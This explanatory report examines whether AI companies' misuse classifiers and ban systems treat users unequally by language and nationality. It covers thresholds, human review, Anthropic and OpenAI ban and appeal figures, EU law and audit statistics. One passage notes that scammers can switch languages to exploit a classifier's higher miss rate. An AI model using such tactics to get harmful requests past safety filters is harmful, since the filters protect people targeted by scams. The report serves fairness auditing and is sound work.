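The calculation assumes that a false flag on one of a user's prompts doesn't make another more likely. In practice, false flags probably cluster, because people return to the same subjects and write in the same way. In an extreme case, the classifier might wrongly flag a tenth of the prompts from a few users, such as security testers, and none from anyone else. If the average false positive rate is 0.1%, this affects 1% of users, and nearly all of them collect three flags within 200 prompts and are banned. At an average of 0.5%, the service bans about 5% of users. Clustering therefore causes more wrongful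 bans at the lower rate and fewer at the higher one, so the gap between the groups shrinks back to fivefold. But the service would ban the same few people again after every successful appeal unless the company also fixed the classifier.

Flags can also add up across people. Anthropic warns API customers, who build their own products on Claude, based on thresholds for violations across their entire API account. A homework app with 50 students who each send 200 harmless prompts would collect about 10 false flags at a false-flag rate of 0.1% and about 50 at 0.5%. If the threshold were 30 flags, the app would almost never reach it at the lower rate and almost always would at the higher one. Chance variation matters less in a large account, so even a modest difference in rates between languages can determine which businesses get warnings.

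### A threshold for each language

A company could instead give each language its own threshold, much as the payment researchers did for countries. It would run harmless text in each language through the classifier and set the threshold at the score that only 0.1% of the text exceeds. The effect on misses depends on why the false positive rate was high. The table shows two possible causes for an invented classifier whose scores follow bell curves.

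| Language and threshold | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| English, shared threshold | 0.1% | 10% |
| **Hindi, if all scores are too high** | | |
| Shared threshold | 0.5% | 4% |
| Separate threshold | 0.1% | 10% |
| **Hindi, if harmful and harmless text overlap more** | | |
| Shared threshold | 0.5% | 20% |
| Separate threshold | 0.1% | 37% |

If the classifier scores all Hindi text too high, a separate threshold for Hindi gives it the same error rates as English. The older toxicity classifier had this kind of problem, with typical scores far higher in Portuguese than in French. If the classifier is worse at telling harmful Hindi from harmless Hindi, as HaloGuard seems to be, a separate threshold still equalises the false positive rates but nearly doubles the number of harmful requests missed. Out of 1,000 Hindi requests for help with scams, the classifier would miss about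 170 more, and many of the people targeted would be Hindi speakers.

Some people will object that two users with the same score should get the same treatment. This objection is weak when all Hindi scores are too high, because a Hindi prompt is then less risky than an English prompt with the same score, and a shared threshold treats equally risky prompts differently. The objection is stronger when the same score indicates the same risk in both languages. A higher threshold for Hindi would then let through some Hindi prompts that are more likely to be harmful than some English prompts the company blocks, even if misuse is equally common in both languages. Whether that is acceptable depends on the type of harm and the consequences of a flag.

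Separate thresholds by region make more sense for a score built on addresses and cards, because what those signals show about a user varies by region. They are harder to justify for a classifier that uses only text, since its errors come from the language and not the user's location. Nino's prompts would be held to a different threshold whenever she connected to Amsterdam.

Separate thresholds also give misusers a reason to switch languages. A scammer whose English prompt is flagged can try again in Hindi. This incentive already exists under the shared threshold in the second case, where the miss rate is 20% in Hindi and 10% in English, but separate thresholds strengthen it by raising the Hindi miss rate to 37%. The company could treat a sudden change of language as suspicious, but it would then also suspect bilingual users.

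A better answer is to keep the shared threshold for sending prompts to a slower second check, and use the separate thresholds only to decide which flags count towards a ban. For requests about weapons, the company could reasonably use a strict threshold in every language and accept that some harmless users will get refusals, as long as those refusals don't get them banned.

### What a reviewer can correct

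The second check may be a person. According to X's *DSA Transparency Report*, reviewers look at some of the content that the social network's models flag, while X acts on other flags automatically, based on how accurate the model has been in the past. This saves reviewers' time for doubtful cases, but a model that is accurate overall can still be inaccurate in one language. Suppose 95% of a model's flags are on English text, of which 98% are correct, and 5% are on Hindi text, of which half are correct. Overall, about 96% of flags are correct. A company that looked only at the overall figure might automate penalties in both languages, and Hindi speakers would lose a review that they need far more than English speakers do. Calculating accuracy separately for each language would avoid this.

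Human review can reduce errors for everyone and still widen the relative gap between languages. If reviewers who read English clear 80% of the false flags on English prompts, a false positive rate of 0.1% falls to 0.02%. If reviewers who rely on translations clear only half of the false flags on Hindi prompts, a rate of 0.5% falls to 0.25%. Innocent Hindi speakers would then be 12.5 times as likely to be penalised as innocent English speakers, up from five times before review.

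If a faulty translation caused the classifier's mistake, a reviewer who reads the same translation will see the same apparent threat and may confirm it in good faith. A reviewer who reads the original can notice that the "threat" is an idiom or a song lyric. Reviewers also need to know the subject. A Russian speaker without a technical background may find Nino's requests more alarming than an English-speaking security engineer reading a clumsy translation would.

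Reviewers are less independent when they know the classifier's score. To clear a prompt that the classifier rates 97% likely to be harmful, a reviewer has to go against the score and take responsibility if the prompt was harmful after all. A reviewer at an AI company who checks an account because it has three flags already knows that it looked suspicious, unless the company mixes in unflagged cases, as the British benefits department does.

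As with the British model, when reviewers uphold false flags, they make the classifier look more accurate than it is. A company with a rule like X's could then handle more such flags without human review.

### Bans, appeals and reversals at Anthropic

Appeals are the last chance to correct a mistaken ban, and they are among the few parts of the process for which an AI company publishes numbers. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for January to June 2026. For July to December 2025, it reports 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. The table also includes two earlier periods and the shares calculated from these figures.

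| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as a share of bans | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

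Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose about 25-fold. A larger share of the bans may have been mistakes, or Anthropic may have become more willing to reverse them. The totals may also cover different kinds of violations. The editions for late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and the first half of 2025 mention only violations of the usage policy, while the two more recent editions also mention the terms of service and the rules on supported regions.

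The 10.6% is the share of appeals that succeeded, not the share of legitimate users who were banned (the false positive rate) or the share of bans that were mistaken. If Anthropic decided every appeal correctly and every unappealed ban was justified, 42,000 bans were wrong, or about 0.4%. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the number would be about 1.2 million. Calculating a false positive rate also requires the number of legitimate accounts. If there were 100 million, the rates would be 0.04% and 1.2%.

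Neither assumption is very likely. Innocent people have more reason to appeal than people who know they broke the rules, so mistakes should make up a smaller share of the bans that aren't appealed. But some innocent users give up, and Anthropic may wrongly reject appeals from others. Some appeals also concern bans from an earlier period.

Appeals may also under-represent some language groups. Users have to log in with the banned account to reach Anthropic's form, then argue their case when they may have been told little about why they were banned, which is harder for people who read and write English poorly. For example, Anthropic might mistakenly ban 1,000 English speakers and 1,000 Bengali speakers. If 10% of the English speakers and 2% of the Bengali speakers appeal, and half of the appeals in each group succeed, Anthropic would reverse 50 bans for English speakers and 10 for Bengali speakers.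 It might conclude that it makes fewer mistakes with Bengali speakers. Dividing reversals by appeals would not reveal the problem either, because the success rate is 50% for both groups.

Anthropic does not break these worldwide totals down by language or country, and the overview of its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) has no such breakdown either. The report covers May to December 2025 and only the Claude.ai features that fall under the EU law. Its detailed figures are in a separate spreadsheet. Anthropic says the official template does not always suit a service like Claude.ai.

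### OpenAI's mistaken suspensions

OpenAI's published figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the data cover users in the EU and that OpenAI breaks figures down by country only where the law requires it, as with government orders. OpenAI classifies warnings as suspensions of service, so its count of suspensions includes people who never lost access. When it takes several actions over one piece of content, it counts each one separately.

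In June 2026 OpenAI announced on its status page that an issue had caused some accounts to be "incorrectly suspended". Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a dated copy of the notices, shows that the problem began on 5 June. OpenAI restored accounts that day, found more affected users in the evening, and closed the incident the next morning. The notices don't include the number of accounts or the cause, so they can't show whether the mistake affected some countries more than others.

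One user's complaint concerns what happened to people who appealed quickly. An American in the Baltics, Madbaron, in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, claims to have appealed before most Americans were awake and to have received an automatic rejection. OpenAI then restored the accounts of people who had waited. A support agent replied that staff had reviewed the case manually, that the ban came a day before the mass suspension, and that support could not reopen a final decision. Outsiders can't check whether a person reviewed the appeal. But the user recalled the bans as "probably on Thursday", and 5 June was a Friday, which fits OpenAI's account of the dates. (The agent dated the mass suspension to 5 July, apparently by mistake.)

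Even if OpenAI is right about this case, making appeal decisions final is a bad rule for a system that sometimes makes many errors at once. The user quotes an email in which OpenAI's support staff sympathise with people whose appeals were decided "before a broader fix was in place". If staff find and fix such faults mainly during American working hours, users in Europe and Asia are more likely to appeal before the fix.

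### Reasons and complaints under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act gives some users a right to an explanation and a proper complaint. It protects people in the EU whatever their citizenship, so it can help Nino in Warsaw but not the student in Dhaka or the Russian subscriber in New Zealand. The text, published by the Council of the EU (2022), imposes more duties on some kinds of service than on others:

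| Duty | Services that must comply |
|---|---|
| Describe moderation tools and human review in the terms of use | All online intermediaries |
| Publish yearly reports with accuracy indicators and possible error rates for automated tools | All except small firms |
| Give users specific reasons for a restriction | Hosting services |
| Offer a free complaint system for at least six months after a decision | Online platforms, except small firms |
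| Break accuracy down by official EU language | Very large online platforms |
| Assess risks to fundamental rights and give approved researchers access to data | Very large online platforms and search engines |

A hosting service stores information that users provide. If it suspends an account because of that information, it must tell the user which facts it relied on, which rule the user broke, whether it used automated tools and how to challenge the decision. A letter that mentioned only a large number of signals would hardly meet that standard.

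But the duty applies when the restriction is based on something the user provided that is illegal or breaks the terms. A ban for phishing prompts seems to meet that condition, but a ban for using a suspicious IP address or being suspected of living in Moscow meets it less clearly, because it may not concern anything the user wrote.

An online platform must handle complaints without discrimination and may not decide them by automated means alone, though the original ban can still be automatic. A user whose complaint fails can go to an independent dispute body, free or for a nominal fee, but its decision does not bind the platform. Before suspending someone who frequently posts clearly illegal material, a platform must give a warning and consider the proportion of illegal items as well as their number. Considering the proportion would also protect the heavy user in the earlier example, who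 received three false flags over 1,000 prompts.

It is less clear how much of this applies to chatbots, because a private conversation doesn't spread information to the public. Anthropic considers only some aspects of Claude.ai to be covered by the law. OpenAI's EU report includes ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, its catalogue of customised chatbots, its developer forum and the first version of its video generator Sora. OpenAI says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" through the complaint system.

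### Which AI services face the strictest duties

The strictest duties under the Digital Services Act apply to services that the European Commission designates because they have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and it must meet the additional duties by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* notes that it is the first generative AI service in this tier. Anthropic calculated that its EU user numbers were "well below" the threshold in the six months to October 2025. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that X's chatbot Grok was already under investigation under the Act.

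ChatGPT's designation as a search engine does not oblige OpenAI to publish accuracy by language, because that duty applies only to very large online platforms. Even if the duty did apply, it would cover only the official languages of EU countries, which do not include Russian, Hindi, Bengali or Arabic. A company could comply fully without reporting how often it wrongly flags people who write in those languages.

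Platforms that already have to publish transparency reports have not done it well. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared eight large social networks' first reports in a common EU format with 630 million records of individual moderation decisions. It found problems with consistency and completeness at all eight. X submitted almost no records for the first 56 days of the period, and YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. Earlier research cited in the paper found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation, but their records of individual decisions did not describe those decisions as fully automated, so the two sources conflicted on whether a person had reviewed them.

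Researchers may learn more by requesting data themselves. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that approved researchers will be able to ask OpenAI for data on systemic risks, which include risks to fundamental rights. Those researchers could try to obtain data on flags, bans and reversals by language, including languages that are not official in the EU.

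OpenAI could resist a data request on two grounds. The law lets a company propose different data if a request would expose trade secrets or seriously weaken its security, and revealing details of misuse detection could do both. OpenAI could also argue that the designation covers search, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, and not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating chat as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not yet decided.

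## How to measure a gap between groups

If researchers obtain OpenAI's flags by language, they will still have to work out which flags were mistakes. Researchers without that data can only send prompts or open accounts and see what happens. Either way, if they compare many languages, one will look worst by chance even when the system treats them all alike.

### Harmless prompts in several languages

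The simplest test from outside is to send harmless prompts in several languages to a guard model and count the flags in each language. The prompts should ask for the same things, but translating them can change their tone or meaning, so an auditor should instead have native speakers of each language write about the same situation. For example, an English speaker and a Bengali speaker can each ask for help as a tenant who has lost the key to her own flat, writing as they would on their phones. Other native speakers then check that the prompts are harmless, without knowing how the model labelled them.

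*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recommends also writing a harmful version of each prompt that keeps as much of the wording as possible, so that the test measures misses too. It also recommends prompts that mix languages or scripts, for communities that write that way.

Matching the situations lets the auditor compare results pair by pair. Suppose a guard model allows 480 of 500 harmless requests in both English and Bengali, flags 5 in both, flags 3 only in English and flags 12 only in Bengali. The false positive rates are 1.6% and 3.4%, but only the 15 requests with different outcomes provide evidence of unequal treatment. If language made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to be flagged only in English or only in Bengali, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time. That is fairly good evidence if the auditor set out to test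 Bengali, but poor evidence if Bengali was the worst of 20 languages, since chance could easily produce such a split in one of them.

For many languages, auditors would have to write such a test from scratch. Mustafa and Wu found that current safety tests largely leave out Central Asia, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and much of sub-Saharan Africa. The languages with the most native-written tests, such as Arabic, Indonesian and Bengali, tend to be the ones institutions have invested in.

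Commercial chatbots are harder to test than public guard models because the auditor sees only whether the chatbot answers. A refusal may come from the chat model or a separate classifier, and the company may record a flag even when the chatbot answers normally.

### Accounts that differ in one signal

Prompts alone can't test how a company treats payment cards, addresses or time zones. For that, an auditor could open pairs of accounts that differ in one signal, as researchers test employers by sending applications that differ only in the applicant's name. One account in each pair might have a Polish card and the other a Georgian one, with a coin toss deciding which account gets which card. Both would connect from homes in Warsaw and send similar harmless prompts.

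If the accounts with Georgian cards lost access more often, the company might distrust Georgian cards, or it might distrust any card that doesn't match the user's location. Repeating the test from Tbilisi, where the Polish card would be the mismatched one, would help tell these explanations apart.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between ban rates of 1% and 2%, an auditor running such a test would need about 2,300 accounts of each kind. But companies look for thousands of new accounts with similar prompts when they trace fraudulent networks, so the company might ban every account in the test for that pattern, regardless of the card used.

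Audits also have legal limits. Opening accounts under invented names breaks many services' terms, and the legal consequences vary by country. Forging passports is a crime, so a test of identity checks would need real people of different nationalities who know that they might lose their accounts and be unable to open new ones. An auditor also should not help people get around regional rules, or use a shared address if the test could get it blocked for hundreds of strangers.

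A company could remove some of these obstacles by authorising a test. Its lawyers could approve the design, hold the list of test accounts, and keep it from the staff who run misuse detection, who might otherwise treat those accounts more leniently.

### Reviewing traffic that nobody flagged

A company can measure its errors on real traffic. Staff already review some flags, but reviewing only flagged prompts gives precision and not the false positive rate, because nearly all harmless prompts are in the unflagged traffic. These invented figures show the difference:

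| | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged prompts | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| – harmless, according to reviewers | 1,000 | 500 |
| **Precision** | 50% | 50% |
| **False positive rate** | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Reviewers who saw only the flagged prompts would find that half the flags were wrong in each language, but they couldn't tell that a harmless Bengali prompt was five times as likely to be flagged as a harmless English one.

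If misuse is rare, the company can approximate the false positive rate by dividing the number of harmless flagged prompts by the number of all prompts, as in the table. But it can't know that misuse is rare, or how much of it the classifier misses, until someone reviews a random sample of unflagged prompts. Suppose reviewers read 5,000 unflagged English prompts and find 5 harmful ones. At that rate, about 1,000 of the 998,000 unflagged prompts would be harmful, which would mean the classifier misses about half of all misuse. Because this estimate is based on only five harmful prompts, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 70%.

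Reviewing more of the doubtful cases would improve the estimate. The company could review one in 10 of the prompts that scored just below the threshold and one in 1,000 of the rest, then count each harmful prompt it found as 10 or 1,000, respectively. It should also sample the prompts with the lowest scores, because a classifier that works poorly in a language may give low scores to obvious threats.

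Reviewers should read flagged and unflagged prompts mixed together, in the original language, without seeing the account's history or whether the classifier flagged each prompt. Their mistakes matter most among the unflagged prompts. If they wrongly judge 1% of harmless prompts to be harmful, they will report about 50 harmless prompts in the sample of 5,000 as misses, ten times the number of real misses. A second reviewer should therefore check every unflagged prompt that the first judges harmful.

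### A gap that appears by chance

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags exactly 10% of harmless prompts in each of ten languages, and an auditor tests 100 prompts per language. The measured rates will still differ by chance. In simulations reported in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, the gap between the highest and lowest rates averaged 9.2 percentage points.

A short calculation gives the same answer. The standard deviation of each measured rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The highest and lowest of ten draws from a bell curve are about 3.1 standard deviations apart on average, which makes about 9.2 points. The simulated gap grows with the number of languages and shrinks slowly as the auditor adds prompts:

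| Prompts per language | 2 languages | 10 languages | 20 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 points | 9.2 points | 11.1 points |
| 200 | 2.4 points | 6.5 points | 7.9 points |
| 400 | 1.7 points | 4.6 points | 5.6 points |
| 800 | 1.2 points | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

A permutation test shows whether an observed gap is larger than chance would produce. The auditor splits all 1,000 results at random into ten groups of 100 and records the gap between the best and worst groups. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the gap tends to be when language makes no difference. If only 1% of the random splits produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, chance is a poor explanation. In the five-system test, the large Qwen3Guard's false positive rates differed by 11.2 points between the best and worst languages, but random splits produced an average gap of 11.6 points.

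When randomly assigning results to groups to estimate the gap expected by chance, the auditor has to keep related results together. A user's 200 prompts about the same software project are not independent, and neither are 200 test sentences built from a few templates. The five-system test had only about 20 templates per language for implicit hate, which made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as it would have been with independent sentences.

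#### Why the usual margin of error fails

Auditors often calculate a margin of error with a bootstrap. They draw 100 results at random from each language's 100, allowing repeats, and recalculate the gap. After repeating this thousands of times, they report the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

This doesn't work for a best-to-worst gap. The gap can't be negative, and it is zero only if all ten rates are identical, so the range will almost never include zero even when the true gap is zero. In the simulations with ten languages, the range never included zero. When the true gap was 10 points, it included the true gap only 64% to 76% of the time, instead of 95%.

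Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that several other common summaries of differences between groups also overstate them. For the variance, they give the size of the error:

expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance

In the example, the true variance between languages is 0 and the sampling variance is 3², so the measured variance averages 9. Each bootstrap draw adds about as much random variation, which raises the average to about 18. Lum and colleagues propose a "double-corrected" estimate that subtracts both amounts. In their test on real income data, the usual measures showed statistically significant differences between groups, but the corrected one did not.

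They also warn against dropping small groups to avoid noisy results, since this leaves out people who may already be marginalised. An auditor with only 60 Georgian prompts should still report the Georgian rate, with its wide margin of error.

#### How many prompts are enough

If the false positive rate is 10%, an auditor needs about 200 prompts per language for an 80% chance of detecting one language whose rate is 10 points higher, and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference. These numbers hold for comparisons of 5 to 20 languages. The auditor needs a separate sample of this size for harmless prompts, for harmful prompts, and for each type of harm they want to compare.

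Everyday false positive rates are probably far below 10%, which makes testing harder. If a classifier flags none of 200 harmless prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. An auditor would need about 3,000 prompts in each of two languages to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5%, and more to compare additional languages. An outside auditor who can't run that many can use deliberately tricky prompts, which produce more errors, but the result won't show how often ordinary users are flagged. A company has enough real traffic to measure this rate directly.

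### Deciding who counts as Georgian

A company can compare flag rates across prompt languages without asking users anything. Comparing nationalities is harder because services seldom know a user's nationality, and the available substitutes often misclassify migrants such as Nino.

Random labelling mistakes usually make a gap look smaller. If the false positive rate is 5% for Georgians and 1% for everybody else, and one-fifth of the people an auditor labels Georgian are not, the measured Georgian rate will be 4.2%. But mistakes about migrants aren't random. People whose signals conflict are hard to label, and the same conflicts make them more likely to be flagged. If the auditor groups accounts by network location, a false flag on a Georgian using a client's Dutch VPN will raise the measured Dutch rate and leave the Georgian rate unchanged.

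Auditors sometimes estimate group membership instead. American researchers can use a person's surname and neighbourhood to calculate their probability of belonging to each racial group. A person with a 70% probability of belonging to a group then counts as 0.7 of a member. This weighting can badly distort a comparison. If every user had a 50% probability of being Georgian, the measured rates for Georgians and others would be identical, whatever the real difference.

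*De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) offers ways to estimate or limit this distortion under different assumptions about how accurate the probabilities are. It describes the American methods as quite accurate for whole populations, but says the distortion can be substantial when the average probabilities differ a lot from the groups' true shares. Estimates of nationality from a username and an IP address would probably be much less accurate, and the company could misuse them.

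Instead of guessing, a company could ask a random sample of users for their nationality, country of residence and first language, and keep the answers away from the staff and systems that decide on bans. It should ask before flagging anyone, because banned users are hard to reach. Some people will decline, perhaps especially those who fear that their nationality already counts against them.

Identity checks also reveal nationality, but only for users the company chose to check, so the records can't show whether it checks Georgians too often. They could show whether people in New Zealand who uploaded Russian passports lost their accounts more often than people there who uploaded French ones, provided the company compared users who had looked equally suspicious beforehand.

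### Sensitive data under EU law

EU data protection law gives extra protection to certain kinds of personal data, including data that reveals ethnic origin. The law doesn't name nationality or language, but they may be covered when they reveal someone's ethnic origin. A company that wants to test for ethnic bias therefore needs a legal basis for using the data the test requires.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) provides one by adding Article 4a to the AI Act. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an article from an association of privacy professionals. The law firm guide DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the conditions for providers of high-risk AI systems:

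- The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must not be enough.
- The company must limit reuse, secure the data and control who can see it.
- It must not pass the data to other parties.
- It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and record why it needed the data.

The article also covers other AI systems, with conditions, if the data is strictly necessary to address bias likely to affect fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A misuse classifier could plausibly qualify, but a simple list of blocked addresses might not count as an AI system. Because the data can't be passed to others, outside auditors may have to send their tests to the company, as the journalists in Amsterdam did with the city. DLA Piper also notes that the article creates no general duty to look for bias, so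 a company may lawfully choose not to look.

Privacy advocates worry about giving companies more freedom to handle sensitive data. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies recommended a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards for such use, according to National Law Review. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, argues that the final law weakens or complicates the safeguards. The wider rules may change again, because EU governments agreed their position on a separate package of data laws only in October 2026, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

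### What Anthropic checked with Clio

Anthropic has run a similar audit by topic rather than by language. Its Clio system uses Claude models to summarise conversations, group similar ones and describe each group, so that most staff can study usage without reading the conversations. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) analysed a random sample of 500,000 Claude.ai conversations, including unflagged ones. A Claude model rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and the researchers compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged.

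Flags and ratings broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Groups with many flags but low ratings suggested false positives. These included requests for help with CVs, combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters, and security-related programming questions. Groups with high ratings but few flags, such as translations of sexually explicit text, suggested misses.

Tamkin and colleagues don't report flags by language, although Clio could have compared them, since it records each conversation's language and its interface can display both language and classifier scores. They tested Clio in 15 languages, but only on how well it sorted artificial conversations by topic. Its accuracy ranged from 93% in Georgian to 95% in English. These results don't show whether the classifiers wrongly flag Georgian more often. They also say that Clio doesn't support analysis by geography, in order to protect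 civil liberties. This restriction makes Clio less useful for surveillance, but it also prevents checking for unequal flags by country.

Anthropic could take Russian and English conversations on one topic, such as network programming, and compare how many of those rated harmless had been flagged in each language. This would cost little, since the researchers estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

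The ratings would be the audit's weak point. If the rating model and the classifier both label a harmless Hindi idiom as a threat, the audit will count the flag as correct. The researchers compared the model's ratings with human judgments on 200 conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged. The rank correlation was 0.84, but they don't report results by language. Before using the ratings to compare languages, Anthropic would need native speakers to repeat this check in each language.

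Clio's privacy protections could also hide small groups. For ordinary research, it discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, which might remove Georgian security testers. Anthropic's safety staff can run it without that limit and trace results back to accounts, so the protection then depends on restricting who has access. In the researchers' test, about 10% of raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from this kind of output, which is a reason not to treat that test as a guarantee. However, Anthropic could report false positive rates by language without publishing any descriptions of conversations. It would need to report only how many harmless conversations it sampled in each language and how many of those its classifiers had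 flagged.
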